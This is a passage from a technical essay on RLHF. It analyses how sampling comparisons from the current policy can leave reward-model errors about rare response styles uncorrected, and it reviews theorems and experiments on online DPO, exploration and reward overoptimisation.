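With 64 pairs that contain both styles, the standard error of the estimated gap is 0.25, half the reward model's mistake. Sampling from the reference policy would produce 64 such pairs in 128 comparisons. At β = 0.05, getting the same number of pairs takes about 5,500 times as many comparisons, which for most developers amounts to blocked learning.

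If the correction starts, it speeds up. At β = 0.1, reducing the error from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the frequency of useful pairs from 1 in 75 to 1 in 28. But if a few raters happen to dislike B and the error grows to 0.6, the frequency drops to 1 in 200, which delays the evidence that could correct the error. These figures assume the exact solution.

### The missing disappointment

A consumer who overrates soup will order it, find it disappointing and lower her estimate. The rater in the two-style example nearly always sees two responses in style A. Her choice of the better one helps the reward model distinguish good style-A responses from bad ones, but it doesn't show whether style A itself is overrated.

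Research on learning from experience usually finds that learners correct their overestimates but not their underestimates. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect. For example, a diner who never orders a dish again after one bad tasting never finds out that it was bad luck. They offered the effect as another explanation for apparent risk aversion and resistance to change, which people usually attribute to individual or organisational traits.

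The bias can arise even if the learner never gives up an option completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner who tries an option twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive but only once more if it is negative. The option's results have a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A first average of +1 shrinks, on average, to about 0.17 after ten more results, while one of −1 shrinks only to −0.67 after one more. Across all learners, the mean final average is −0.14, and about 59% end up below zero. This version fits RLHF better than outright avoidance, because a policy normally makes an underrated style rarer without eliminating it.

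Allowing for the amount of evidence does not entirely remove the effect. Denrell shows that ideal Bayesian learners, who make this allowance, form estimates that are right on average across all the options they might face. Yet if good early results lead them to sample more, most of these learners still end up with estimates below the average value they expected at the start. The bias reverses if learners take larger samples after poor results than after good ones.

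Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove a more general result about choosing among several options. Suppose a better record makes an option more likely to get the next trial, but doesn't affect how the trials it doesn't get are divided among the other options. Then the option's observed average will, in expectation, be too low or exactly right. In their simplest example, an experimenter tries two treatments once each and gives the third trial to whichever did better. If both treatments have a true success rate of 50%, the formulas give an average observed success rate of about 44% for each.

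These results all concern learners who see the payoff of the option they choose. On-policy comparisons don't show that payoff directly, and with two styles this also removes the asymmetry. Only the gap between the styles affects the comparison, so overrating A is the same mistake as underrating B. The mistake persists in whichever direction it began, and over many training runs neither style would do worse than the other on average. A chance lead of 0.5 is not unusual, since it is one standard error after 16 comparisons between equally good styles.

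The asymmetry returns when there are more styles. Suppose the reference policy writes in ten styles equally often, raters like them all equally, and the reward model's score is off by 0.5 for only one of them.

| | Overrated style meets another style | Underrated style meets another style |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | 1 pair in 9 | 1 pair in 670 |
| β = 0.05 | 1 pair in 1,200 | 1 pair in 99,000 |

At β = 0.1, the overrated style takes up 94% of responses, but the other nine styles still appear often enough for raters to choose against it. At β = 0.05, raters have almost no responses in other styles left to prefer. This supports Casper and colleagues' warning that underestimated features disappear, and it limits how far we can expect raters to correct overestimated ones.

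### Restoring the correction

Asking raters to score each response on its own brings back the consumer's disappointment, because an overrated style then gets lower ratings than the reward model predicted. In the two-style example, suppose these ratings have a standard deviation of 1, so that the average of 16 ratings estimates a style's value with a standard error of 0.25. At β = 0.1, if the reward model scores A too high, raters need to score only about 17 responses to see 16 in style A. If it scores B too low instead, they must score about 2,400 responses to see 16 in style B. Absolute ratings thus correct overestimates quickly but underestimates slowly, because the policy rarely produces the underrated style, as in the hot stove effect.

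*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) argues for asking raters about such values directly, for a different reason. How often people choose one response over another can be a poor guide to how much better it is, and real datasets typically contain only one comparison of each pair. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), however, notes that comparing responses is often easier and more reliable than scoring them. The advantage would shrink if raters' scores were much noisier than assumed here, or if their standards drifted as they got used to style A.

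Developers can keep using comparisons if they pair each response from the current policy with one from the reference policy. Since the reference policy writes A and B equally often, half of all pairs then contain both styles, whatever the current policy does and however small β is. The correction proceeds as fast as it would have at the start. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) use this pairing in their algorithm in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*. They say that drawing both responses from the current policy can lead to too little exploration when β is small, even if the reference policy covers the good responses well, as in the two-style example.

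The reference policy can only supply kinds of response it already writes. If it writes B once in 100 responses and the current policy almost never does, about 1 pair in 100 is useful. The factor p(1 − p) creates a second difficulty. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, point out that when the comparison policy is much worse than the current one, raters will consistently choose the current policy's response even if it is far from the best available. If training has improved the policy's responses by 5 points in other respects, a comparison carries about one thirty-eighth of the information of one between evenly matched responses. They propose replacing the comparison policy at intervals with a more recent one. In the two-style example, though, a more recent policy may already have stopped writing B, so the replacement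 would need to be varied as well as good.

Another option is to generate many responses and choose which ones to show. Sampling usually costs much less than a rater's time. At β = 0.1, a developer could generate 75 pairs, find the one that contains both styles and send only that one to a rater. The developer doesn't need to know in advance which styles matter. Shen and colleagues recommend selecting the set of pairs that most increases the determinant of the information matrix, which favours pairs that differ in many directions and for which the rater's choice is uncertain. This rule can find B only if the reward model's features distinguish it from A, and at β = 0.05 the developer would have to generate about 11,000 pairs for each useful one.

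Comparisons are also more useful if they are collected before the policy reaches the exact solution, at stages when B is still fairly common. Casper and colleagues note that too little policy training between rounds of feedback wastes information in the labels developers already have, while too much moves the policy into regions where the reward model is unreliable.

None of this is enough if the reward model is too simple to represent what raters want. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analyses a loop that pairs each policy response with one from a reference policy, and concludes that retraining can still reinforce the errors that the policy exploits. In one of the paper's simulations, the reward model learns from perfect absolute ratings, which give the true value of each sample. The policy first approaches the best possible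 output, then drifts away from it. This drift was particularly likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true values, and a larger one could improve the outcome substantially. The simulated reward model also kept only its 50 most recent samples, whereas the consumer remembers every meal.

Gauthier and colleagues propose making the policy anticipate the next retraining. Their method raises or lowers a response's appeal depending on whether its score should rise or fall once the reward model learns more. In principle, this would bring B back before any rater had asked for it. However, the practical version estimates the coming change from how the reward model's predictions changed in its latest update. Those predictions are unlikely to change in B's favour if no recent comparison contained B.

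### What judgements within one style reveal about another

So far, the reward model could learn about B only from comparisons with A. Real reward models generalise, so judgements within one style can change the score of another, much as a bowl of soup changed the consumer's estimate for wine.

Let A be full answers and B short clarifying questions. Suppose that 0.3 of the reward model's 0.5 error comes from overvaluing length and 0.2 from undervaluing clarifying questions. Full answers vary in length, so raters can correct the first part by comparing full answers alone. Once they do, the gap falls to 0.2, and at β = 0.1 the policy asks a clarifying question 12% of the time. About 1 pair in 5 then contains both styles, up from 1 in 75, and raters can correct the rest directly.

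The same generalisation can do harm. Perhaps raters prefer longer full answers because these explain more steps, but would find longer clarifying questions annoying. A reward model that values length the same way in both styles will learn from the full answers that longer is better, and give clarifying questions lower scores for being short. If this raises the error from 0.5 to 0.7, only about 1 pair in 550 contains both styles.

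Spillover helps when the two styles differ in traits that also vary within the common style, and raters value those traits the same way in both. It is misleading when raters value a trait differently in the rare style, or when the trait only correlates with what they like in the common style. Comparisons within the common style don't help the reward model score traits found only in the rare style.

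*Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests how well reward models carry judgements across styles. A language model rewrites good and bad answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. A reward model that judged content alone would score highly both on the hard cases, where the worse answer has the more elaborate style, and on the easy cases, where the better answer does.

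In many reward models, the features that carry a misleading preference for formatting from one response to the next also carry useful information. *SteerRM* (2026) suppresses internal features that respond to formatting, using features identified in one reward model to correct others. This improved results on the hard cases by 14.2% for one model and 28.4% for another. Results on the easy cases fell, probably because some models also used those features to judge clarity and structure.

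Removing one misleading association may also strengthen another. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), reward models rely on several correlated features that each carry some information about quality, so correcting for length, for example, can shift optimisation towards another feature. Rewards may even depend on how typical a response is of a particular language model. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds weak but statistically significant correlations between the two, which account for about 1% of the variation in reward rankings on average and for 4–16% with individual models. With a small β, training can turn even a slight advantage of this kind into the policy's dominant style.

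Spillover can also help a reward model keep up with a changing policy. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) starts with a reward model trained on older responses and repeatedly adapts it to the latest policy's responses. The policy trained faster and generalised better than with an unadapted reward model. But this transfer runs from old responses to current ones, whereas correcting an underrated style would require transfer from the responses the policy produces now to those it has stopped producing.

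The two aims can conflict when developers decide how to use their old comparisons. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) deals with reward models that are too simple to fit human preferences everywhere and become less accurate as the policy moves away from their training data. Its method refits the reward model to the original comparisons, giving more weight to pairs the current policy is likely to produce. Without any new judgements, this led to better policies than standard RLHF on summarisation and chatbot tasks.

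In the two-style example, the same weighting works against B. Half of the comparisons collected from the reference policy contain both styles and could expose the error. At β = 0.1, each of these gets a weight of 0.027, while a pair of A responses gets 3.9, or 148 times as much. Ackermann and colleagues mention a standard way to flatten such weights, and taking the square root of each weight would reduce the ratio to about 12. Reweighting is unnecessary for a reward model flexible enough to score both styles correctly, and training it with the old mixed pairs at full weight would work better.

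## What theorems say about training on the model's own outputs

Theorists have studied this loop mainly through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats β × log(policy probability / reference probability) as a response's reward, so an error in the reward is also an error in the policy. Online DPO repeats the training with new pairs of responses from the latest policy. Xie and colleagues prove that online DPO can miss the better of two responses for a very long time. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves that online DPO approaches the right policy exponentially fast, while any method that keeps sampling from the starting model is much slower.

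### A better response that never turns up

The proof by Xie and colleagues uses a prompt with only two possible responses, with rewards of 1 and 0.5. The reference policy produces the better one with probability exp(−1/(8β)). If both samples are the worse response, the rater compares two identical texts, and the DPO loss is the same for every policy. Nothing in the loss then moves the policy away from the reference, so the next pair comes from the same distribution. With probability slightly over one third, this continues for ½exp(1/(8β)) rounds of one comparison each.

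| β | How often the reference policy writes the better response | Rounds it can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 in 12 | 6 |
| 0.02 | 1 in 518 | 259 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 268,000 | 134,000 |

A small β lets the optimal policy depart further from the reference policy, so the proof can use a rarer response that is still worth finding. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy would write the better response 99.95% of the time. The response's rarity under the reference policy, rather than β itself, makes the sampling worse. Xie and colleagues have in mind responses like novel, correct proofs, which a model is unlikely to produce by chance.

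This theorem concerns gaps in the starting model's coverage. The policy never changes in the proof, so the training loop can't narrow the range of responses, and a fixed set of comparisons from the reference policy would fail in the same way. Exposure bias is closer to the paper's warning, stated without proof, against drawing both responses in a comparison from the current policy.

Their remedy pairs responses from the current policy with responses from the reference policy and adds a bonus for optimism to the training loss. The bonus favours policies that give less probability to the responses the reference policy has already produced. In the two-response example, suppose the first pair contains the worse response twice. Comparing identical responses cannot separate the reference policy from the optimal one, but the bonus can, because the optimal policy hardly ever produces that response.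 The algorithm therefore switches to the optimal policy and samples the better response. The reference policy will probably supply the worse response, so the rater can now compare the two. If the optimistic guess had been wrong, the comparisons would have shown that too.

With this method, the number of comparisons needed depends on how well the best possible sampling distribution would cover all the policies considered, and no longer grows exponentially with 1/β. If there are only two possible responses, sampling each half the time covers every policy to within a factor of 2.

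The bonus makes the training problem harder to solve, more so as β shrinks, and the evidence that it helps in practice is weak. Xie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds, with another model as the rater. On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, the version with the bonus scored 29.4%, against 27.3% for ordinary iterative DPO, but they warn that a different random seed can shift such results by three or four points. They also drew both responses from the current policy, so the experiment did not test drawing one of them from the reference policy.

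### Batches that improve the next batch

Kim and colleagues study policies that multiply each response's reference probability by exp(θ·φ), where φ is again the list of features and θ holds their weights. The target policy is the exact solution of the training objective with the raters' true rewards. Its coverage by a sampling policy is the smallest number C for which, in every direction,

variance of the features under the target policy ≤ C × variance under the sampling policy

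A large C means that raters rarely see the differences that matter for the target in the sampling policy's outputs. In the two-style example, C for the current policy is about 38 at β = 0.1 and 5,500 at β = 0.05, which is also how many times as many comparisons it needs as the reference policy.

The theorem follows how C changes during training. Let r be the distance between the current weights and the target's, and C(r) the worst coverage of any policy within that distance. C(r) is never more than exp(2r). Kim and colleagues show that, with high probability, a batch of n comparisons from the current policy brings the next estimate to within a distance r′ of the target, where, leaving out a logarithmic factor,

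r′² = A × C(r) / n

and A does not change from round to round. If r′ is smaller than r, the next policy lies in a smaller region around the target. Every policy in that region has better coverage, so the next batch teaches more and the region shrinks again.

The table below shows an example of this with C(r) = exp(2r), a starting distance of 3 and batches of 403 × A comparisons. The last column assumes the developers keep sampling from the starting policy and pool everything they collect.

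| Batches | Distance, sampling from the latest policy | Distance, sampling from the starting policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.057 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.053 | 0.50 |

The on-policy distance levels off near 0.05 because each update in this algorithm uses only the latest batch, and reducing the distance further would take a larger batch. With batches a tenth of this size, the guaranteed distance after one round would be 3.2, no better than at the start. For the first round to guarantee an improvement, the batch size must exceed a threshold proportional to the starting policy's worst-case coverage. In the two-style example, this threshold is about 460 comparisons at β = 0.1 and 1,800 at β = 0.05, if each round's error is treated as one standard error.

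Kim and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, reaching a distance ε with a fixed set of comparisons sampled from the starting policy takes at least on the order of C/ε² comparisons, whatever method is used to analyze them. On-policy DPO needs about R²/ε² or C comparisons per round, whichever is larger, where R is the largest possible starting distance. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of R/ε. If C = 10,000, R = 9.2 and ε = 0.01, and constants are ignored, fixed data require 100 million comparisons, while on-policy sampling requires about 6 million over seven rounds.

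*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) finds that, in a simplified model, frequent high-quality responses strengthen DPO's learning signal.

Kim and colleagues' experiments are consistent with the theorem but don't isolate its mechanism. On a summarisation task, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model for five rounds, with a larger reward model as the rater. On-policy DPO kept improving, while DPO on the first round's data levelled off and then got worse. But the on-policy version used new comparisons every round, while the other reused the first batch five times, so some of the difference may come from the number of comparisons rather than from which policy generated the responses. A third version, with five fresh batches from the starting policy, would have separated the two explanations.

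### Why both theorems can be true

Xie and colleagues describe the wait before a good response first appears. Kim and colleagues describe what happens once the policy produces enough good responses. They accept that the wait is unavoidable when the first samples come from the reference policy, and their batch-size threshold accounts for it.

They also assume that the target policy varies by at least λ in every direction, and the batch size they require grows in proportion to 1/λ. The two-response example violates this assumption almost completely. At β = 0.05, its target policy writes the worse response once in 2,000 times, so λ is about 0.0005. At β = 0.01, λ is below one in a quadrillion, and the required batch is far too large for the guarantee to be useful. The reference policy still has excellent coverage in this example by the variance definition, because a target that hardly varies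 is easy to cover, but an on-policy learner close to such a target would hardly ever see the two responses side by side.

Whether real preferences satisfy the assumption depends on the trait. A good assistant asks clarifying questions on some vague prompts and not others, so its responses vary and raters can keep correcting the value assigned to questions. If the assistant should always do something, such as give the right answer to a sum, the target's responses barely vary in that respect. The assumption is also harder to satisfy with more features. This theorem uses feature vectors of length at most 1, so λ cannot exceed 1 divided by the number of features, or 1/4,000 for a model with 4,000 features.

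### Slow learning that theory counts as success

Two other results seem to remove the need for deliberate exploration. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that always acts on its current estimates, with no bonus for optimism. The learner draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy. Its total loss from using imperfect policies grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

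The KL penalty explains this. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy that solves the training objective can make a response more than exp(1/β) times rarer than it is under the reference policy. This keeps learning from being blocked, but the same factor multiplies the bound on the total loss, so the theorem still allows learning too slow for any real training budget. The factor is 7.4 at β = 0.5, about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 485 million at β = 0.05.

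*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) proves a stronger result under a weaker criterion, which is only whether the reward model ranks the best response first. When the learner draws all its responses from the current policy, the total loss from wrong first choices stays finite however long training continues. The reward model can finish learning which response is best while the policy's other probabilities are still wrong.

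This result is encouraging for anyone who will use the reward model only to pick the best response, but it does not favour on-policy sampling. Kang proves that comparisons from the reference policy also work well, with an expected error that falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. Both results require the best response to beat every alternative by a fixed margin, which Kang defends as a restriction to differences that users would notice. This assumption may fail, because a language model can usually write a second response that differs from the best one only by a comma, and two styles may be equally good.

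The protection from the KL penalty also disappears if developers move the reference policy. All these theorems assume that the penalty is for departing from the original model. Some training methods instead penalize departure from the previous round's policy, and Kim and colleagues point out that the effects then compound. K rounds with the same rewards produce the same policy as a single round with β divided by K, so five rounds at β = 0.1 amount to one at β = 0.02. They tested REBEL, a method of this kind, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A version they modified to counter the compounding was still improving in the fifth round, at 44.1%.

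### Which errors count

The goal of learning also differs between the consumer model and coverage theory. Della Lena and colleagues sum the variances of all the consumer's estimates, so an error about wine counts as much as an equal error about bread. Coverage theory counts an error only where the target policy would act on it.

Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, supply the formula behind this weighting. They show how sharply the training objective curves around the target policy, and it follows that a small error in the rewards lowers the objective by about

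variance of the error across the target policy's responses / (2β)

Suppose the target policy asks a clarifying question in 30% of its replies and insults the user in one in a million. If β is 0.1, misjudging the value of clarifying questions by 0.1 points lowers the objective by about 0.01 points. The same mistake about insults lowers it by about 1/210,000 of that amount. Under the consumer model, the two errors would be equally serious.

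By this standard, nothing is wasted when raters stop seeing a policy's worst responses, and popularity-biased sampling can be efficient if the popular responses are the ones the target policy would produce. Feng and colleagues designed their sampling method to reduce errors fastest in the directions where the objective is most sensitive.

The formula holds only for small errors. If the reward model overrates insults by 1.4 points, their odds rise by a factor of exp(1.4/0.1), or about a million, and the policy will produce them about as often as everything else. Raters will then see plenty of insults and can correct the mistake. If it underrates clarifying questions by 1.4 points, their share falls from 30% to about one reply in 2.8 million. This error is very serious by coverage theory's standard, but on-policy samples will contain too few clarifying questions for raters to notice it.

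Coverage theory's standard seems better for a reward model that will train one policy, from one reference policy, at one value of β. The consumer standard makes more sense when developers reuse a reward model, since preferences that didn't matter for the old policy may matter for a new one. Reuse is common, and both Kim and colleagues and Feng and colleagues used publicly released reward models as raters for their own policies. The consumer standard also suits anyone who wants to know what people prefer, regardless of how a particular model uses that information.

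### Choosing which responses to compare

Feng and colleagues' method, PILAF, draws both responses from the current policy half the time. Otherwise, it draws one from a version of the policy pushed slightly further from the reference policy and the other from a version pulled slightly back towards it. They tested it on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a simulated rater and β = 0.1. The table gives final values of the training objective, so they are comparable only within a column, where higher is better.

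| Source of the responses | Feedback in large batches | Feedback at every training step |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy only | −13.68 | −7.11 |
| Current policy and reference policy | −12.80 | −8.96 |
| PILAF | −12.30 | −6.42 |

The middle row shows results for the pairing that Xie and colleagues recommend, used with their modified loss. This combination did better than on-policy sampling in one setting and worse in the other, so adding reference responses doesn't reliably improve results.

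Feng and colleagues also started training from a policy that had overfitted to old data. With on-policy sampling, the policy drifted away from the reference policy while its reward gains shrank. With PILAF, it reached a higher reward and drifted much less, and the researchers suggest that wider exploration let it escape a poor region. But PILAF's adjustment is too small to restore a style that the policy has almost stopped producing. In the two-style example at β = 0.1, it would raise the frequency of useful pairs only from 1 in 75 to about 1 in 70.

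Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, analyse a similar mixture, assuming that training uses the exact average of unlimited comparisons. When every response is equally likely to appear, the error shrinks by a roughly constant factor per training step. When some pairs match a response the model currently favours with one it disfavours, each step roughly squares the error, which reduces it far faster once the error is small. The choice of pairs can therefore affect training speed even if every response appears in training.

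The closest formal relative of the correlation-breaking bundle is a sampler that Kim and colleagues build from optimal experimental design. A G-optimal design is a sampling schedule that makes the least certain prediction as certain as possible. For the consumer with four goods, one G-optimal design is to try each good alone, equally often. Every bundle of the same length then has the same prediction variance. Della Lena and colleagues also found this schedule to be the fastest. A G-optimal design sets the whole schedule in advance, whereas the correlation-breaking bundle is the best single next step from an uneven history.

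Comparisons show only differences between responses to the same prompt, so Kim and colleagues first measure each response's features relative to an average for its prompt. They choose a spread of responses for every prompt, then decide how often to use each prompt. Half the data come from this design and half from the current policy. In the first round, the designed half makes the reward estimates roughly right everywhere, so the updated policy covers the target policy well. In the second round, the updated policy's own responses make the estimates more accurate for the responses the target policy will give. Two rounds are enough, and the number of comparisons needed doesn't depend on the starting policy's coverage or on λ.

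This sampler would be hard to use on a language model. It requires a list of possible responses to every prompt and a fixed set of features that describes them, and Kim and colleagues do not settle whether the problem must be solved separately for each prompt. Their experiments do not test the sampler. Its guarantee, like the others, also assumes that some reward function the model can represent describes the raters correctly.

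### When no reward function fits

The preferences of a group may not fit any set of scores. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with three people, each of whom ranks three responses consistently. In terms of styles, their rankings could be:

| | Favourite | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Clarifying question | Short answer | Detailed answer |
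| Rater 2 | Detailed answer | Clarifying question | Short answer |
| Rater 3 | Short answer | Detailed answer | Clarifying question |

Two of the three prefer a short answer over a detailed one, two prefer a detailed answer over a question, and two prefer a question over a short answer. These majority preferences form a cycle, so no set of scores can reproduce them.

The best-fitting reward model then depends on which policy wrote the responses. Munos and colleagues prove that it matches each response's average win rate against the policy that supplied the data, even though it gets individual pairs wrong. If the policy writes all three styles equally often, they all get the same score. If it writes short answers half the time and the others a quarter each, clarifying questions win 54% of their comparisons and detailed answers win 46%. Clarifying questions then score about 0.17 above short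 answers, and detailed answers about 0.17 below. Even unlimited comparisons from the same policy would not change these scores.

Here, a style's frequency helps its strongest rival rather than the style itself, because the rival is compared with so many responses it can beat. With β at 0.1 and a reference policy that writes the three styles equally often, the next policy asks a question 82% of the time. A reward model fitted to that policy's responses ranks detailed answers first, since they beat questions. As the loop repeats, the top-ranked style can keep changing each time the policy does. Reweighting old comparisons to match the current policy, as Ackermann and colleagues do, would change the reward model's ranking but could not make the model fit all three pairs.

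Munos and colleagues propose replacing the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts which one people will choose. It can represent the circle of preferences directly, and its prediction for a pair essentially does not depend on how often the policy produces that pair. They then train the policy towards a Nash equilibrium, a mixture of responses that no other policy beats more than half the time. In this example, the mixture has an equal share of each style. The preference model must still be trained on a pair, or something similar, before it can predict the result, so it does not speed up learning about responses that the policy no longer produces.

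## Experiments with simulated raters

To test these theorems on language models, researchers need thousands of judgements from a rater whose true preferences they know. Researchers do not know people's true preferences, so they usually use a simulated rater instead, which is a large reward model that stays fixed throughout the experiment. A smaller reward model learns from the simulated rater's choices, and researchers can measure how far the two models disagree about any response. They can also repeat a training run with different random seeds, which would be very expensive with human raters.

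Simulated raters don't reproduce the way human raters get tired, change their minds and learn from what they read. They also can't report that both candidates are bad, or write a better one. The experiment treats a simulated rater's preferences as true by definition, so if the rater undervalues a style because its training data contained few examples, that mistake counts as the true preference. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on pairs of human-written stories ranked by Reddit votes. It agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs, but they warn that this doesn't establish how well it judges stories written by a policy after training.

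Raychev and colleagues then trained smaller models to imitate this one. Those that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on human-written stories than those that gave only the verdict. But when these models judged fresh pairs from a policy in training, the policy reached a higher peak with the verdict-only model in seven of eight matched settings. With one reasoning model, the policy's rating peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. All the pairs were on-policy, but the smaller models were never trained on the large model's judgements of them. On-policy sampling can correct a reward model only if the rater judges the new responses and the reward model is trained on those judgements.

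### When the questions stop early

The case for fresh comparisons goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Its reward model was fitted to choices between clips one or two seconds long. In some runs contractors made the choices, and in others a program always chose the clip with the higher true score. The comparisons normally continued throughout training, so the reward model kept learning about the agent's latest behaviour.

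In one variation, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training. The reward model then captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, it sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score any. This is likely because an untrained agent loses many points and wins few, so the early clips contained little evidence about the value of scoring.

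The reward model in this case lacked evidence about behaviour the agent had not yet learned. Fresh comparisons can supply that evidence, but they help much less with behaviour the agent has given up. The Pong agent also started from scratch, with no KL penalty to keep it near the behaviour in the early clips. A language model starts out competent and usually has such a penalty, so the same failure should be less severe in RLHF.

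### Four rounds of fresh comparisons

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF to study overoptimisation, in which the policy's score on the learned reward model keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls. The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models 70 or 160 million, and the simulated rater 7 billion. In each round, the latest policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public benchmark, and the simulated rater chose between them. The researchers trained a new reward model on these choices, then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They used eight random seeds for every version of the experiment except one, which had four.

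The KL penalty was very weak (β = 0.0001). In the exact solution, a style that scored just 0.001 below an equally common style would become 22,000 times rarer than that style. Training stopped long before that point, but the penalty did little to constrain the policy.

After a single round, the true reward fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the initial model passed about 200. With more rounds, and a policy restarted from the initial model each time, it stayed positive. The gap between the learned and true rewards narrowed, although the gains flattened after the third round. Wolf and colleagues also varied which comparisons the reward model learned from:

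| Comparisons used | Number in round four | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Latest round only | 1,000 | Well above round one |
| Equal shares from every round | 1,000 | Slightly higher again |
| All comparisons so far | 4,000 | Highest |

The first row is good evidence for on-policy sampling, although this version had only four seeds. The reward model had no more comparisons than in round one, so the improvement must come from which responses it was trained on. The second row suggests that older responses are worth keeping even when they replace newer ones, but the benefit is small. Most of the advantage of keeping everything probably comes from having four times as many comparisons.

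These results can't rule out exposure bias, because Wolf and colleagues measured the gap between the rewards only on responses the policy produced. If the reward model badly underrates clarifying questions and the policy has stopped asking them, the error has no effect on the measured gap. It may keep the true reward lower than it could be, but an average over all responses would not reveal the cause.

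An appendix to the paper describes a possible end point for the loop, a reward model that is "performatively stable". If developers train a policy on such a model and then refit the model to the new policy's responses, they get the same model back. It is as accurate as possible on the responses it leads to, but it can still be wrong about others. In the two-style example, a reward model that drives out style B completely could be stable, since no later comparison would contradict it. However, Wolf and colleagues do not expect the loop to converge steadily to a stable model, because a small change in the reward model can lead PPO to a very different policy.

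### Did the reward model fail, or the policy?

Wolf and colleagues also compared restarting each round of policy training from the initial model with continuing from the previous round's policy. With equal shares of comparisons from every round, the restarted policies improved each time. The continued policies overoptimised again in the second round, and their average true reward stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. The researchers attribute this to falling entropy, meaning the policy's outputs had become less varied.

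This seems to have had another cause, at least at first, although it looks like exposure bias because a policy that writes only a narrow range of responses gives the rater little to compare. The two versions were identical until policy training began in round two. By then, both reward models had learned from the same mix of responses, half from the initial model and half from the first trained policy, so different comparisons can't explain why one policy improved and the other didn't. The versions differed in the policy's starting point, and the continued policy could also move further from the responses the reward model was trained on.

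From round three on, both explanations are possible. A narrowed policy wrote a third of the comparisons in the third round's mix and half in the fourth's. That policy also had less variety to learn from during its own training. PPO can only reinforce responses that the policy produces, so even a perfect reward model would have trouble restoring a style that never appears in them.

Swapping the reward models would help separate the two explanations. If a fresh policy did well with the reward model from the failed runs, policy training would be at fault. If it did badly, the narrow comparisons would have damaged the reward model. Wolf and colleagues do not report such a test.

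Restarting the policy didn't directly add variety to the comparisons, because the latest trained policy still wrote both responses. But the reward models kept improving over the first three rounds, so in this experiment on-policy comparisons did not stop them from learning about the responses that mattered for the average score.

### Reweighting old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues, who reweight old comparisons to suit the current policy, argue that a reward model too simple to match the raters everywhere becomes inconsistent as the policy changes. Even with unlimited comparisons from the initial policy, it would learn the best approximation for that policy's responses rather than the current policy's. The reward model that could learn only whether longer responses are better or worse had the same problem.

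In a toy version of the problem, a response is a point on a plane and the reward model is a tiny neural network. The reward model is accurate near the starting policy but becomes less accurate as the policy moves away, and the true reward starts to fall. Refitting the reward model to the reweighted comparisons lets the policy get close to the optimum in three stages.

Ackermann and colleagues then tested the method on language models, with an 8-billion-parameter simulated rater. The table shows how often the rater preferred the policy's response to the one in the dataset.

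| Task and policy | Standard training | Their method, three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summarisation, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summarisation, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Summarisation, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The reweighting itself may account for little of the improvement. Because such weights can vary enormously, the researchers flattened them, mainly by raising each to the power of 0.001. A pair that should count 148 times as much as another then counts only about 0.5% more. Their method also changes the KL penalty, so that each stage penalises departures from the latest policy instead of the initial one. In a test with one random seed, that change alone raised the win rate on summarisation from 59.6% to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% after two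 stages and 71.7% after three. With standard training, the win rate had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across three seeds, so the difference between 67.5% and 68.6% could easily be due to chance.

Reweighting also cannot add information about responses that nobody sampled. Suppose the initial policy asks a clarifying question once in a million responses and the latest policy asks one half the time. With 100,000 comparisons from the initial policy, there is only about an 18% chance that even one contains a clarifying question, and otherwise there are no such comparisons to reweight. Even if one does, how the reward model scores clarifying questions depends on one rater's choice.

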